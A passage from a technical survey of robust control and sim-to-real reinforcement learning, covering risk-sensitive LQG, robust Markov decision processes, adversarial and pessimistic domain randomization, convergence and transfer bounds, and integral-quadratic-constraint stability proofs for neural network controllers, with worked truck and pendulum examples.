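β has an upper limit. With σ = 1, the exponential cost is infinite for every controller once β reaches 0.25. The exponential of a squared error grows so fast that, beyond some β, it outweighs the small probability of large Gaussian gusts. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) derives a threshold of this kind for general linear plants.

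In *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, Whittle (1981) extended the method to noisy, partial measurements. He showed that a modified separation principle holds and that a version of the Kalman filter supplies the state estimate.

Jacobson had already noticed that his controllers also solved games against a disturbance, and years later this observation linked them to H-infinity control. If β = 1/(2γ²), the exponential-cost controller is the same as the optimal controller in the H-infinity game with target γ. Its closed loop therefore has a norm below γ, as Cui and colleagues explain, and by the small-gain theorem it stays stable for every model error with a norm of up to 1/γ. The guarantee covers model error even though the designer specified only random noise and an aversion to high costs.

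Usually many controllers keep the norm below γ. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H_∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, showed that the exponential-cost controller is the one that maximizes an entropy integral. This integral runs over all frequencies and drops steeply if the gain at any of them approaches γ. When γ is very large, this controller is the LQG controller, so the designer can move gradually from the average-case controller toward the worst-case one by lowering γ.

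The guarantee covers only errors that enter the equations where the disturbance does, and it limits their combined size. The truck shows what this means in practice:

| β (with σ = 1) | Gain k | Combined error in A and B that can destabilize the loop | Highest b at which the loop is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LQR) | 0.618 | 0.53 | 3.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.667 | 0.55 | 3.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.884 | 0.66 | 2.26 |

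The third column gives the size of the smallest pair of errors in A and B that makes the loop unstable, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. A more risk-averse design tolerates larger errors of this kind, for example a truck whose speed error grows by itself and whose throttle is weak, but it tolerates a smaller increase in b alone. An empty truck, with b = 3, would be unstable under the most cautious of these designs but stable under plain LQR. An engineer who expects b to vary has to include it in the uncertainty set or the distribution of plants.

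Doyle describes another way to combine the average and worst-case views, which is to treat the noise as random and the plant as the worst one in a set. He wrote in 1996 that Fernando Paganini's thesis had largely solved how to analyze a given controller this way, but that some questions about designing one remained open.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning has its own theory of worst-case design. Its basic model, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, and the probability of moving from one state to another under each action. For a robot, these probabilities take the place of the matrices A and B. In a robust Markov decision process, the engineer specifies a set of possible transition probabilities and looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case cost.

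Two papers from 2005 made this practical: Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and Garud Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming*, which he had first circulated as a report in 2002. Both use the equation

v(s) = min over actions a of max over p in P(s, a) of [c(s, a) + λ Σ p(s′) v(s′)]

Here v(s) is the worst-case future cost from state s, c(s, a) is the immediate cost, p(s′) is the probability that the next state is s′, and P(s, a) is the set of distributions that the engineer considers possible after action a in state s. The discount factor λ, a number below 1, makes later costs count for less. A computer starts from any guess for v and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. Without the inner maximum, this is the standard algorithm for an ordinary Markov decision process.

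Finding the inner maximum takes little extra computation if the sets have a suitable form. Nilim and El Ghaoui count how often each transition occurred in the data and include every distribution under which those counts would be reasonably likely. A one-dimensional search then finds the worst distribution, and the whole calculation takes only slightly longer than the ordinary one. In their path-planning example, the robust policy had a much better worst-case travel time than the ordinary policy, even when they only roughly guessed the size of the sets.

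The equation is valid only under an assumption called rectangularity. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) describes it as a form of independence, in which the distribution an opponent picks for one state-action pair does not restrict the choice for any other pair. He warns that the assumption is not always appropriate.

A rectangular uncertainty set can make a robust design too cautious. Consider a drone that flies 3 kilometers out and then back along the same straight route. It flies at 10 m/s relative to the air, and a steady wind blows along the route at up to 5 m/s in an unknown direction. In the strongest wind, one leg takes 200 seconds and the other 600, so a battery that lasts 1,000 seconds is enough for any wind in this range. But a rectangular set treats the winds on the two legs as unrelated, which makes the worst case a headwind in both directions. The trip would then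 take 1,200 seconds, and the robust design would rule it out.

The single-ball test in H-infinity control is conservative for a similar reason, and as with mu-synthesis, accounting for known relations between errors makes the calculation harder. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case cost of a given policy is NP-hard in general. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a short version of Nilim and El Ghaoui's work, notes that the problem also seems hard to solve over a finite number of steps when the plant is fixed but unknown. It solves an easier problem in which the plant may change at every step, which gives an upper bound on the cost.

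As a compromise, Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, assume that every transition distribution is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions, or factors, and that only the factors vary independently. One of their motivating examples is a patient whose genes affect the course of a disease at every stage. Under these assumptions, the worst-case policy is still efficient to compute. In two numerical examples, their policies outperformed those based on a standard rectangular set, both in the worst case and on the nominal model. Rectangularity remains the usual assumption, and *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* introduces it as the condition under which the classical algorithms still work.

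These methods need a list of states, but a robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022), Zhang, Wang and Boedecker therefore put the uncertainty set on the model's parameters. As a first-order approximation, they replace the search for the worst parameters with a penalty on how strongly the value of the next state depends on those parameters. They warn that too large a set makes the policy overly cautious. Their preferred set allows larger errors in the parameters that affect the value most.

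They tested the idea on a cart that has to swing up a pole. After training on one nominal model, the policy scored about 24 percent higher than standard reinforcement learning across a range of pole masses. Its gain across a range of pole lengths was about 10 percent, slightly less than that of a policy trained with a simpler set.

### Training on the worst simulators

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, brought conditional value at risk into domain randomization with a small change to the training procedure:

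1. Draw a batch of simulated plants and run the current policy once on each.
2. Sort the runs by return and keep the worst 10 percent.
3. Update the policy using only those runs.

Training uses all the runs at first and only the worst ones later, because the early policy fails nearly everywhere. The method can also use data from the target robot to update the distribution of plants.

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested EPOpt on simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper whose torso mass ranged from 3 to 9. Policies trained at a single mass did badly when the mass was very different, but the EPOpt policy kept hopping over the whole range. In another test, they fixed the mass at 6 during training and varied only friction, damping and the inertia of the motors. The policy still tolerated a broad range of masses, though narrower than when training had also varied the mass. This suggests that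 training on difficult plants can help with modeling errors that the training did not include. However, the evidence comes from one simulated robot, and the training and test plants came from the same simulator.

Like the scenario approach, EPOpt can miss rare plants. If one truck in a thousand is empty, 82 percent of batches of 200 trucks contain no empty one, and the worst 10 percent of such a batch are loaded trucks with unfavorable gusts. Discarding 90 percent of the runs also makes each update noisier, so training needs more simulation to reach the same accuracy.

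### Training against an adversary

A second learning algorithm can also search for bad cases. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Morimoto and Doya, 2005) takes its game between controller and disturbance directly from H-infinity control. The controller tries to maximize a payoff equal to the reward plus γ² times the disturbance's energy. The disturbance is chosen to minimize the same payoff, so the added term penalizes large disturbances. The algorithm learns a value function, which estimates the future payoff from each state, and uses it to compute both the best command and the worst disturbance.

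The learned controller matched the one from H-infinity theory when the pendulum was near its upright position, where the dynamics are almost linear. It also kept working on the full nonlinear swing-up task when the pendulum's weight and friction changed, while a standard learning algorithm failed.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) scaled the idea up to neural networks in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. One network controls a simulated robot, and another, the adversary, applies forces to chosen points on the robot, such as its feet. The adversary's reward is the robot's reward with the sign flipped. Training alternates between the two networks, updating each for several iterations while the other stays fixed. On several simulated walking and balancing robots, these policies scored higher on average than policies trained without an adversary, and their scores varied less between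 training runs. They also performed better when mass and friction changed.

Like the random networks that disturbed OpenAI's robot hand, the adversary can react to the robot's motion and so imitate some model errors. For example, a force that always opposes the motion resembles extra friction. But the engineer chooses the maximum force, and no calculation converts that limit into a range of masses or delays that the policy will tolerate. The learned adversary may not be the worst one, since it too comes from an imperfect search.

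The alternating scheme can also produce a policy that makes the plant unstable, particularly if the initial policy is not robust enough to withstand the adversary. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) found this when they examined the scheme on linear plants with quadratic costs, where the right answer is known from theory.

The starting point matters in the truck example. Suppose the adversary pushes the truck with a force proportional to the speed error x and receives a penalty of γ²w² for a push w, with γ = 1.6. If the controller starts at k = 0.5, it removes half of the error at each step, and a push of 0.5x restores it. Each step then adds x² + 0.25x² to the adversary's score and subtracts 2.56 × 0.25x², for a net increase of 0.61x². Because the error never shrinks, the total score grows without limit, and a slightly stronger push makes the truck unstable. At k = 0.9, holding the error steady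 takes a push of 0.9x, and the penalty is larger than the amount added to the score. Every k between 0 and 2 is stable without an adversary, but with this one, training has to start with k between about 0.80 and 1.08 for the game to have a finite value.

Zhang, Hu and Başar proposed training the adversary to near its best response before each controller update. If the initial controller is robust enough, this method provably converges to the optimal controller and keeps the loop robustly stable throughout training. Cui and colleagues later showed, for a related algorithm, that the number of adversary updates per controller update doesn't have to grow as training proceeds. They also showed that small errors, such as those from noisy data, leave the result close to the optimum. These proofs are for linear plants. A neural network policy for a walking robot has no comparable guarantee, although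 the limit on the adversary's force prevents it from winning by pushing ever harder.

### Pessimistic domain randomization

Adversarial training requires a second learner, which makes it harder to set up than plain domain randomization. SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization), by As and colleagues, keeps the usual domain randomization procedure and adds a penalty. The policy maximizes the average reward while keeping the average of a separate safety cost, such as the number of collisions, within a budget.

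A policy that meets the budget in simulation may exceed it in reality. As and colleagues prove a limit on the difference:

real cost ≤ mean simulated cost + (λL/(1 − λ)) × mean gap

The gap is the distance between the simulator's and the real plant's distributions of the next state. L measures how steeply the future safety cost can change with the state, and λ is again the discount factor. With λ = 0.99, the gap is multiplied by 99L, so even small errors in the simulator can matter. L may also be very large for a walking robot, because a small difference in where a foot lands can decide whether the robot falls.

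Computing the gap exactly requires data from the real plant, so SPiDR estimates it from how much simulators' predictions differ. At every step, it runs the same state and action through n simulators with different parameters, computes the variance of their predictions, and adds this variance, multiplied by a weight, to the safety cost. The policy thus learns to avoid situations where the outcome depends strongly on the unknown parameters. In simulated tests, eight simulators were enough, and training took only slightly longer.

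Under the safety theorem, a policy that meets the budget with the penalty included also meets it on the real plant, provided the penalty is at least as large as the true gap, scaled by the factor above. To justify using the variance, As and colleagues assume that the real dynamics are within some distance ε of the average simulator, and that the simulators' predictions always differ to some degree. Their bound on the gap includes a term proportional to ε, which adding simulators cannot reduce. The engineer therefore still needs a bound on model error, which is implicit in the choice of weight.

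SPiDR was tested on two robots, each with policies from five training runs. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a target past obstacles, with five trials. A four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow speed commands, with ten trials, and its safety cost counted the steps in which any joint was in the outer quarter of its range. SPiDR met the safety budget on both robots. Ordinary domain randomization met it in simulation but clearly exceeded it on the real robots. On the car, ordinary domain randomization also earned less reward, because it drove faster and overshot the target. On the Go1, the two methods lost about the same amount of reward in moving from simulation to the real robot.

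As and colleagues tune the penalty weight partly on the real robots. They recommend starting with a large weight and lowering it until the measured safety cost approaches the budget. The first trials can be safe without any real data only if the initial weight is large enough, which is a matter of judgment. A rival robust method completed only about 12 percent of the Go1 trials, but it had been trained on a single nominal simulator, so the comparison is weak evidence about its underlying idea.

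Two simpler remedies also failed. Training the car with a lower budget, even zero, reduced the safety cost on the real car but not enough, partly because the training algorithm could not meet a zero budget even in simulation. In a separate simulated test, widening the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make domain randomization safe.

That simulated car trained on a simple model without tire forces or detailed motor dynamics, and the test model included both. SPiDR was the only method that met the budget, even though none of its simulators contained those forces, so their predictions could not differ because of them. The cart example suggests how this can happen. If the simulators differ only in motor strength, their predictions of the cart's next position differ in proportion to the command, so the variance of those predictions, and with it the penalty, grows with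 the square of the command. Like the command penalty in LQR, this lowers the gain, which also helps against a delay that no simulator includes. But the variance would be the same whether the real delay was 5 milliseconds or 50, so the engineer can't use it to determine how large the penalty's weight needs to be.

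## 2018 to 2026: Domain randomization tested and analyzed on linear systems

Since 2018, several groups have tried domain randomization on linear plants with a quadratic cost, because they can calculate for such plants how close a policy comes to failing and how much better another policy would do. A trial on a real robot shows whether a policy worked, but seldom shows either of these. On linear plants, the groups can also compare the result with the optimal controller and sometimes prove that the method works.

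### Reinforcement learning on Doyle's plant

Venkataraman and Seiler started with Doyle's 1978 plant, where their optimal LQG controller becomes unstable if the plant's gain rises by 0.07 percent. Their policy was a controller with two states and four adjustable parameters. They ran 100 steps of gradient ascent from each of 30,000 random settings and kept the best result. To save time, they calculated every cost and gradient exactly instead of estimating them from simulated runs, so the result is roughly what reinforcement learning would find with unlimited data.

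The best policy's cost was 8.3 percent higher than the LQG controller's. Its loop is stable only if the plant's gain is between 0.9633 and 1.0109 times the assumed value, and it tolerates a phase shift of 0.331 degrees. These margins are slightly better than those of LQG, probably because the search ended before reaching the optimum. A policy that reached the optimal cost would be the LQG controller, so more training would eventually have made this one more fragile.

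They then multiplied the command by 1 + δ during training, with δ drawn uniformly between −b and b, and maximized the average reward. They ran 20 trials for each of b = 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. They measured robustness by the disk margin, a number m such that the loop stays stable when its gain is multiplied by any factor between 1/m and m, and for a matching range of phase shifts. Increasing b raised the disk margin but worsened performance on the nominal plant, so an engineer can use b to trade performance for robustness.

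This works because the objective now accounts for errors in the gain. With b = 0.1, a policy that cannot tolerate a 10 percent rise in gain is unstable on some of the plants, so its average cost is infinite. Randomizing the gain can therefore lead the search to controllers that adjusting the LQG weights could not produce. On Doyle's original plant, no choice of those weights gives a tolerance above 6.25 percent.

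More process noise had the opposite effect and shrank the margins, as Doyle had found. The noise doesn't depend on the controller's commands, so optimizing against it doesn't account for commands that have more effect than expected. It also makes the model's predictions less reliable, so the optimal filter reacts more strongly to each measurement, which makes the controller less robust. With q = 1,000 in Doyle's formulas, raising σ from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the tolerable rise in plant gain from 0.09 to 0.009 percent.

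The simulator also has to hold an unknown constant gain b fixed for the whole episode. Suppose half of all trips use the loaded truck (b = 1) and half the empty one (b = 3). If the simulator instead picked between the two values at random on every step, the mean squared speed error would stay finite for any controller gain k below 0.8, because a bad step is often followed by a good one. But a truck that stays empty for the whole trip needs k below 2/3. A controller with k = 0.75 would therefore pass in the simulator but make the speed error of a real empty truck grow by 25 percent per step.

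The second test used a simplified flexible aircraft, with a slow rigid motion and a lightly damped vibration ten times as fast. The LQG controller had a disk margin of only 1.0091. Venkataraman and Seiler gave the policy three states, one fewer than the LQG controller, so it could not reproduce that controller exactly. In 25 trials without randomization, its cost was 0.0075 to 0.0085, compared with the optimal 0.0072, but its disk margin varied from 1.0131 to 1.31. Policies with similar costs can therefore differ greatly in how much model error they tolerate. As in the first test, randomizing the command raised both the margin and the cost.

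The disk margin includes phase shifts, so training on gain errors alone also improved the tolerance of phase errors on both plants. Venkataraman and Seiler did not prove that this happens in general.

### Designing from an estimated model

In those experiments, someone chose b by hand. Fujinami and colleagues asked how well randomization works if the engineer derives the range from data. They run N experiments on a linear plant with random commands and fit the entries of A and B by least squares. The data also give an ellipsoid around the estimate that contains the true plant with high probability. They compare three designs:

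- Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact and computes the LQR gain for it.
- Robust control minimizes the largest excess cost over the ellipsoid, where excess cost means the cost above that of the best controller for each plant.
- Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over plants drawn uniformly from the ellipsoid.

They illustrate the danger of certainty equivalence with a plant that has one state:

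x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The true a is 1.05, and the objective penalizes control heavily (Q = 1, R = 1,000). If the estimate is 1.01, the LQR gain is −0.0424. With this gain, the state shrinks by about 3 percent per step on the estimated plant but grows by almost 1 percent per step on the real one. An estimate only 4 percent too low causes instability because the heavy penalty makes the optimal controller use barely more control than the estimated plant needs for stability.

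Suppose the engineer knows that a is between 0.96 and 1.06. With noise of variance 1, the designs then compare as follows:

| Design | Gain | Cost on the true plant |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the true plant | −0.106 | 112 |
| Certainty equivalence | −0.042 | infinite (unstable) |
| Domain randomization | −0.081 | 123 |
| Robust control | −0.088 | 117 |

Both methods that allow for error stabilize the plant, at a cost 4 to 10 percent above the lowest possible. Their gains are similar because the average cost is also infinite if the controller fails on any part of the range.

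### Excess cost with much data and with little

With many experiments, all three designs approach the optimal controller, and their excess cost falls in proportion to 1/N. Earlier analyses of robust control had proved only a rate of 1/√N. Leaving out constant factors, the main terms in the bounds are

Certainty equivalence and domain randomization: tr(HF⁻¹)/N

Robust control: d‖HF⁻¹‖/N

The Fisher information matrix F measures how much information one experiment gives about each parameter. H measures how strongly an error in each parameter raises the cost, and d is the number of parameters. The trace adds up the parameters' contributions, while the bound for robust control counts every contribution as if it equaled the largest. If one of 10 parameters contributes 10 units and the others contribute 1 each, the expression with the trace gives 19/N and the bound for robust control gives 100/N.

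When N is large, no method can improve on the trace term by more than a constant factor, so domain randomization is optimal up to that factor. For robust control, Fujinami and colleagues have only an upper bound. They conjecture that its larger term is unavoidable because robust control always optimizes for the most harmful error in the ellipsoid.

The result for domain randomization depends on how the range shrinks. Widening the distribution increases the excess cost in proportion to the distribution's variance. The ellipsoid's variance falls as 1/N, so this excess cost shrinks at the same rate as the estimation error. If engineers kept the range fixed as they collected more data, the excess cost would remain.

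With little data, the theory favors robust control. Each bound is guaranteed only after a minimum number of experiments, and part of that number depends on P, the Riccati solution for the true plant. That part grows with the tenth power of P for certainty equivalence and the eleventh for domain randomization. For robust control, it grows with the fourth power of P or with 1/r², whichever is larger, where r measures how far plants can differ while one LQR gain still stabilizes them all. In the one-state example, P is 112, so the tenth power is about 3 × 10²⁰ and the fourth about 1.6 × 10⁸. These minimums are sufficient but not necessary, and they are far too large for planning experiments.

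Fujinami and colleagues simulated an unstable plant with three states and three commands, and repeated the procedure with 500 random seeds. Robust control and domain randomization both stabilized the plant with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, domain randomization improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. The test approximated robust control with a scenario design that used 30 plants drawn from the ellipsoid. In a second test, on a nonlinear pendulum with unknown mass, length and gravity, domain randomization again did better than certainty equivalence when data were scarce. That test did not include robust control.

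The theory does not yet explain why domain randomization did well with little data. The proven minimum number of experiments is even larger for domain randomization than for certainty equivalence. The ellipsoid very probably contains the true plant, but Fujinami and colleagues could not rule out that the average-case controller does very badly near that plant and well everywhere else. A worst-case design avoids this problem because it limits the excess cost on every plant in the ellipsoid.

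They also assume that the real plant is linear and exactly described by some A and B. Roboticists use domain randomization largely because their simulators have errors that no parameter value can correct, and Fujinami and colleagues list such errors as an open problem. The one-state example shows that randomization may or may not stabilize the plant even when the true parameter merely lies outside the randomized range. Randomizing a from 0.98 to 1.04 gives a gain of about −0.06, which stabilizes the true plant at twice the lowest possible cost. Randomizing from 1.00 to 1.02 gives −0.045, which does not stabilize it.

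### Whether training finds the best controller

So far we have assumed that a computer can find the gain with the lowest average cost. The usual method is policy gradient, which repeatedly changes the gain a little in the direction that lowers the cost. The LQR cost is not convex in K, but for a single plant it has a property called gradient dominance:

J(K) − J(K*) ≤ c ‖∇J(K)‖²

Here K* is the best gain and c is a constant. If the slope ∇J is zero, K must be optimal, so the method cannot get stuck at a worse gain. The average of J over several plants may lack this property. At some gain, one plant might do better with more control and another with less, so their slopes cancel even though another gain is a better compromise.

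*Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that policy gradient finds the best gain for a fixed sample of plants. The proof requires the plants to be so similar that the slopes almost agree. For the loaded truck with Q = R = 1, this condition allows A and B to differ between plants by about 0.00000014, whereas b differs by 2 between the loaded and empty trucks. The condition is probably much stricter than necessary. In the paper's numerical tests, differences between plants made the method fail only when no single gain could stabilize them all. One of these tests varied a pendulum's mass and length by 25 percent in each direction.

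Training also has to start from a gain that stabilizes every sampled plant, because the cost is infinite otherwise. To find one, Fujinami and colleagues first multiply A and B by a number below 1, which has the same effect as discounting later costs. If the number is small enough, the plants are stable even without control. The researchers optimize the gain for the scaled plants, raise the number until the cost has grown by a factor of 2.5 to 4, and optimize again. When the number reaches 1, the gain stabilizes all the original plants.

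The controller is optimal for M sampled plants rather than for the whole distribution. Fujinami and colleagues bound the resulting loss by a term proportional to 1/√M, so halving the bound takes four times as many plants. But their derivation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't apply to a controller optimized on the same plants. A complete proof would also need uniform convergence, as in Vidyasagar's work.

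Roboticists usually draw new plants as they train. Nguyen-Le and Matni proved that, if each batch is large enough, this method also very probably brings the average cost over the whole distribution within a chosen distance of the lowest possible. The batch size matters for safety as well as speed, since a misleading batch could push the gain to a value that makes some plants unstable. Their limit on how different the plants may be is similarly strict, below one millionth for the truck. The cart-pole comparison described earlier is far outside that limit, and they chose its batch and step sizes by trial instead of from the theorem.

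*Policy iteration* takes larger steps. The algorithm in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* works as follows:

1. For each sampled plant, compute the long-run cost and the spread of the states under the current gain.
2. Keep those quantities fixed and solve a linear equation for the gain at which the average slope would be zero.
3. Move only part of the way toward that gain, so that every sampled plant stays stable and the average cost falls.

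A suitable step always exists, and the slope of the average cost approaches zero. This proof requires only that a single gain stabilize all the plants, which don't have to be nearly identical. But it guarantees less, because a gain with zero slope may not be the best one. The proof that the algorithm quickly finds the best gain assumes gradient dominance without proving it.

The stability guarantee covers only the sampled plants, so the gain may still fail on a rare plant that the sample missed, such as the empty truck. All of these convergence proofs also assume that the controller measures the state exactly, so none apply to Venkataraman and Seiler's search on Doyle's plant.

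### Bounds on the loss from simulation to reality

Theorists have also studied how much reward a policy loses when it moves from the simulator to the real plant. The sim-to-real gap is the total reward that the best possible policy earns on the real plant over H steps, minus what the trained policy earns there. If the gap grows more slowly than H, the average loss per step shrinks toward zero as runs get longer.

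*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* bounds this gap for Markov decision processes. Chen, Hu and colleagues assume that one of the simulated plants exactly matches the real one and that training finds the policy with the highest average reward. If the set of plants is finite and every pair behaves clearly differently in at least one situation, the gap grows at most as fast as the cube of log H. Without that condition, or with infinitely many plants that vary smoothly, it grows roughly as √H.

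These bounds apply to policies with memory. In the truck example, the fixed gain of 0.5 has a cost of 1.33 per step on both trucks, while the lowest possible cost is 1. The gap is about 3,300 over 10,000 steps and grows in proportion to H. A policy with memory can infer from the truck's response to the throttle whether the truck is empty, and use the best gain from then on. The theory is thus mainly about policies that identify their plant, as the Rubik's cube hand seemed to do, whereas a standard robust controller has to work without identifying its plant.

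Identifying the plant requires experiments that do no lasting damage. Chen, Hu and colleagues therefore assume that some policy can get from any state to any other in a limited average time. A robot arm that can always return to its starting position meets this condition, but a walking robot that breaks when it falls does not. They show that without this condition, domain randomization can lose reward in proportion to H, the worst possible rate.

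In *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022), Hu, Zhong and colleagues object that the bound for infinitely many plants depends on how likely the simulator is to draw a plant very close to the real one. With several continuous parameters, that probability is usually tiny. If each of 10 parameters has to be within the right tenth of its range, only one draw in 10 billion qualifies.

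They avoid this dependence by analyzing worst-case training instead. Their policy minimizes the largest gap over all the simulated plants, so it doesn't matter how often each plant would be drawn. For linear plants with noisy, partial measurements, they prove that the gap grows no faster than roughly √(δH), where δ measures the complexity of the set of plants. They also prove that no method can do much better as H grows.

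Hu and colleagues recommend worst-case training as an alternative when domain randomization performs poorly, so this result does not show that randomization works on such plants. They assume that the real plant is in the simulated set and is stable without control. The stability assumption excludes Doyle's plant, an upright pendulum and the one-state example with a = 1.05. Like Chen and colleagues, they also assume that training solves its optimization problem exactly.

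### Ranges and uncertainty sets from data

If the set has to contain the real plant, an obvious way to choose it is to use measurements of that plant. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyzes a method that fits the randomization distribution to recorded data by maximum likelihood, meaning it picks the distribution that makes the recorded motions most probable. As the data grow, the fitted distribution concentrates on the true parameters under certain conditions, mainly that the simulator can reproduce the real plant and that different parameter values produce distinguishable behavior.

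This guarantee concerns unlimited data and does not determine how wide the distribution should be after 10 or 100 runs, when randomization is most useful. If the range shrinks too early, the method reverts to certainty equivalence. The fit can also be precise but wrong if the simulator lacks a mechanism. For example, if the recorded robot responds late and the simulator has no delay, the best match may be a simulated robot that is too heavy.

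Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds with a limited amount of data. Patel, Rayan and Tewari (2024), in *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems*, use it for machines that engineers are still designing, such as an airfoil whose shape determines A and B. They train a neural network to predict both matrices from the design and check its predictions on designs it has not seen. They measure the size of each error by its largest singular value, as in the single-ball test. With 200 test designs, they take the 191st smallest error as a radius. A ball of that radius around the prediction for a new design contains its true matrices with probability at least 95 percent.

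The proof requires the new design to come from the same source as the test designs, but it doesn't assume any particular distribution of errors. The engineers know A and B only from noisy measurements, so Patel and colleagues need a further assumption to show that the ball also covers the true values. The 95 percent coverage is an average over designs, so it could be much lower for an unusual one.

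The engineer then has an explicit uncertainty set and can design for the worst case over it. Patel and colleagues alternate between searching the ball for the plant with the highest cost and improving the gain on that plant. They tested the method on 1,000 new designs for each of five simulated systems. The table shows how often their controller and one of the H-infinity designs they compared it with failed to stabilize the true plant.

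| System | Conformal design | H-infinity design (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 26.7% | 89.1% |
| Load positioner | 7.2% | 39.8% |
| Rotary pendulum | 66.6% | 67.3% |
| DC microgrid | 40.7% | 6.5% |
| Nuclear plant | 55.5% | 53.4% |

When the conformal controller was stable, its median excess cost was about 0.1 percent or less on the airfoil, load positioner and microgrid, 15 percent on the pendulum, and 24 percent on the nuclear plant. The H-infinity design accounted for an outside disturbance but not for errors in A and B, so it is a weak baseline.

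If a ball contains the true plant 95 percent of the time and the controller stabilizes every plant in the ball, the controller can fail in at most 5 percent of cases. The much higher failure rates suggest that the controllers did not stabilize every plant in their balls. Some balls may be too large for any controller to do so. A ball of matrices allows an error in any entry, including entries known exactly from physics, so it can be as conservative as the single-ball test that preceded mu.

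The search may also have missed the worst plant. Patel and colleagues state that the cost is concave in the plant's matrices, which would guarantee that an uphill search finds the maximum. But for a plant with one state, the cost is proportional to 1/(1 − s²), where s is the factor by which the closed loop multiplies the state at each step, and this function is convex. With more states, an uphill search can therefore stop at a plant that is not the worst. They acknowledge that their convergence proof assumes the gain stabilizes the whole ball at every step, and that they know of no efficient way to enforce this.

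## 1997 to 2026: Stability proofs for neural network controllers

Once training ends, a neural network policy is a fixed formula, so an engineer can try to prove that its feedback loop is stable. Checking eigenvalues is not enough because a network responds differently to small and large signals. The most direct proofs rely on a 1997 theorem that control theorists developed for components such as saturating actuators and unknown delays.

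### Integral quadratic constraints

Megretski and Rantzer (1997), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, split a feedback loop into a known, stable linear system G and a component Δ that is nonlinear, uncertain or changing over time. Δ turns a signal v into w, and G turns w back into v, as in a mu test. Instead of analyzing Δ itself, the engineer finds an inequality that v and w always satisfy:

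∫ [v̂; ŵ]* Π [v̂; ŵ] dω ≥ 0

Here v̂ and ŵ are the Fourier transforms of the two signals, the star denotes the conjugate transpose, and the engineer chooses the matrix Π(jω) to suit the component. This is an integral quadratic constraint, or IQC. The loop is stable if G satisfies an opposite inequality at every frequency, for some ε above zero:

[G; I]* Π [G; I] ≤ −εI

Together, the two inequalities rule out any signal that sustains itself in the loop. Such a signal would have v = Gw, so the second inequality would make the integral negative, which the first doesn't allow. The theorem also requires that, when Δ is multiplied by any number τ from 0 to 1, the IQC holds and the loop's equations have a well-defined solution. The proof starts at τ = 0, where there is no feedback, and raises τ to 1 in small steps, none of which can make the loop unstable.

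The small-gain theorem is the special case in which Π has 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The IQC then means that w has no more energy than v, so Δ has a gain of at most 1. The condition on G becomes |G|² − 1 ≤ −ε, so G must have a gain below 1.

Other choices of Π describe Δ more precisely, and a computer can search for the best weighted sum of several. *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints, Part I* (1995), an earlier report by Megretski and Rantzer, gives the example of a plant s²/(s³ + 2s² + 2s + 1) with a controller gain k and an actuator that saturates at 1 unit in either direction.

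| What the proof uses about the actuator | Guaranteed stable for |
|---|---|
| Its gain is at most 1 | k below 1.37 |
| Its output is between zero and its input | k below 8.12 |
| It also doesn't change over time | k below 8.90 |
| Its output also never falls when its input rises, and it treats both directions alike | every positive k |

The loop is stable at every positive gain, so the first three limits are conservative. But the small-gain limit of 1.37 has the advantage of holding for any delay in the loop.

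### Replacing neurons with inequalities

A common type of neuron computes a weighted sum v of its inputs, then outputs w = tanh(v). The output is close to v when v is small and levels off at 1 and −1, much like a saturating actuator. For the proof, engineers put all the neurons' tanh functions into Δ. The rest of the network is linear with known weights, so they can include it with the plant in G.

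The simplest inequality for a neuron is a sector bound, which keeps w between the lines αv and βv:

(w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0

For tanh, this holds for every v with α = 0 and β = 1. If |v| never exceeds r, the lower line can be steeper, with α = tanh(r)/r. A slope bound also requires w to change in the same direction as v, and by no more than v does.

The proof also needs a Lyapunov function V(x), which is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. For example, consider the loop

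x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − tanh(x(t))

Without control, the error x grows by 20 percent per step. The policy is a single neuron, so its command cannot exceed 1. The global sector bound (α = 0) cannot prove stability here because it also allows w = 0, a policy that never acts.

Now suppose that |x| is at most 3.99. Within this range w is at least 0.25 times x in size. With V = x², we can add three times the sector expression to the change in V:

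V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) + 3(w − 0.25x)(x − w) = −0.31x² + 1.35xw − 2w²

The right side is negative unless x and w are both zero, and the sector expression is never negative, so V must decrease. The error therefore shrinks at every step and stays within the range where the local bound holds.

A similar proof works whenever α is above 0.2, which is true for |x| below about 5. This is also the true stability boundary, because at x = 5 the error would grow by 1 without control and the largest command only cancels that growth, so no policy with this command limit could stabilize a larger range.

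If the engineer knows only that the factor is between 1.1 and 1.3, not that it is exactly 1.2, the proof requires α above 0.3, and the proven region shrinks to |x| below about 3.3. This is the exact boundary for a factor of 1.3, but with a factor of 1.1 the policy would work up to |x| of about 10. The same V proves stability for every factor in the range, so the guarantee holds even if the factor changes at every step.

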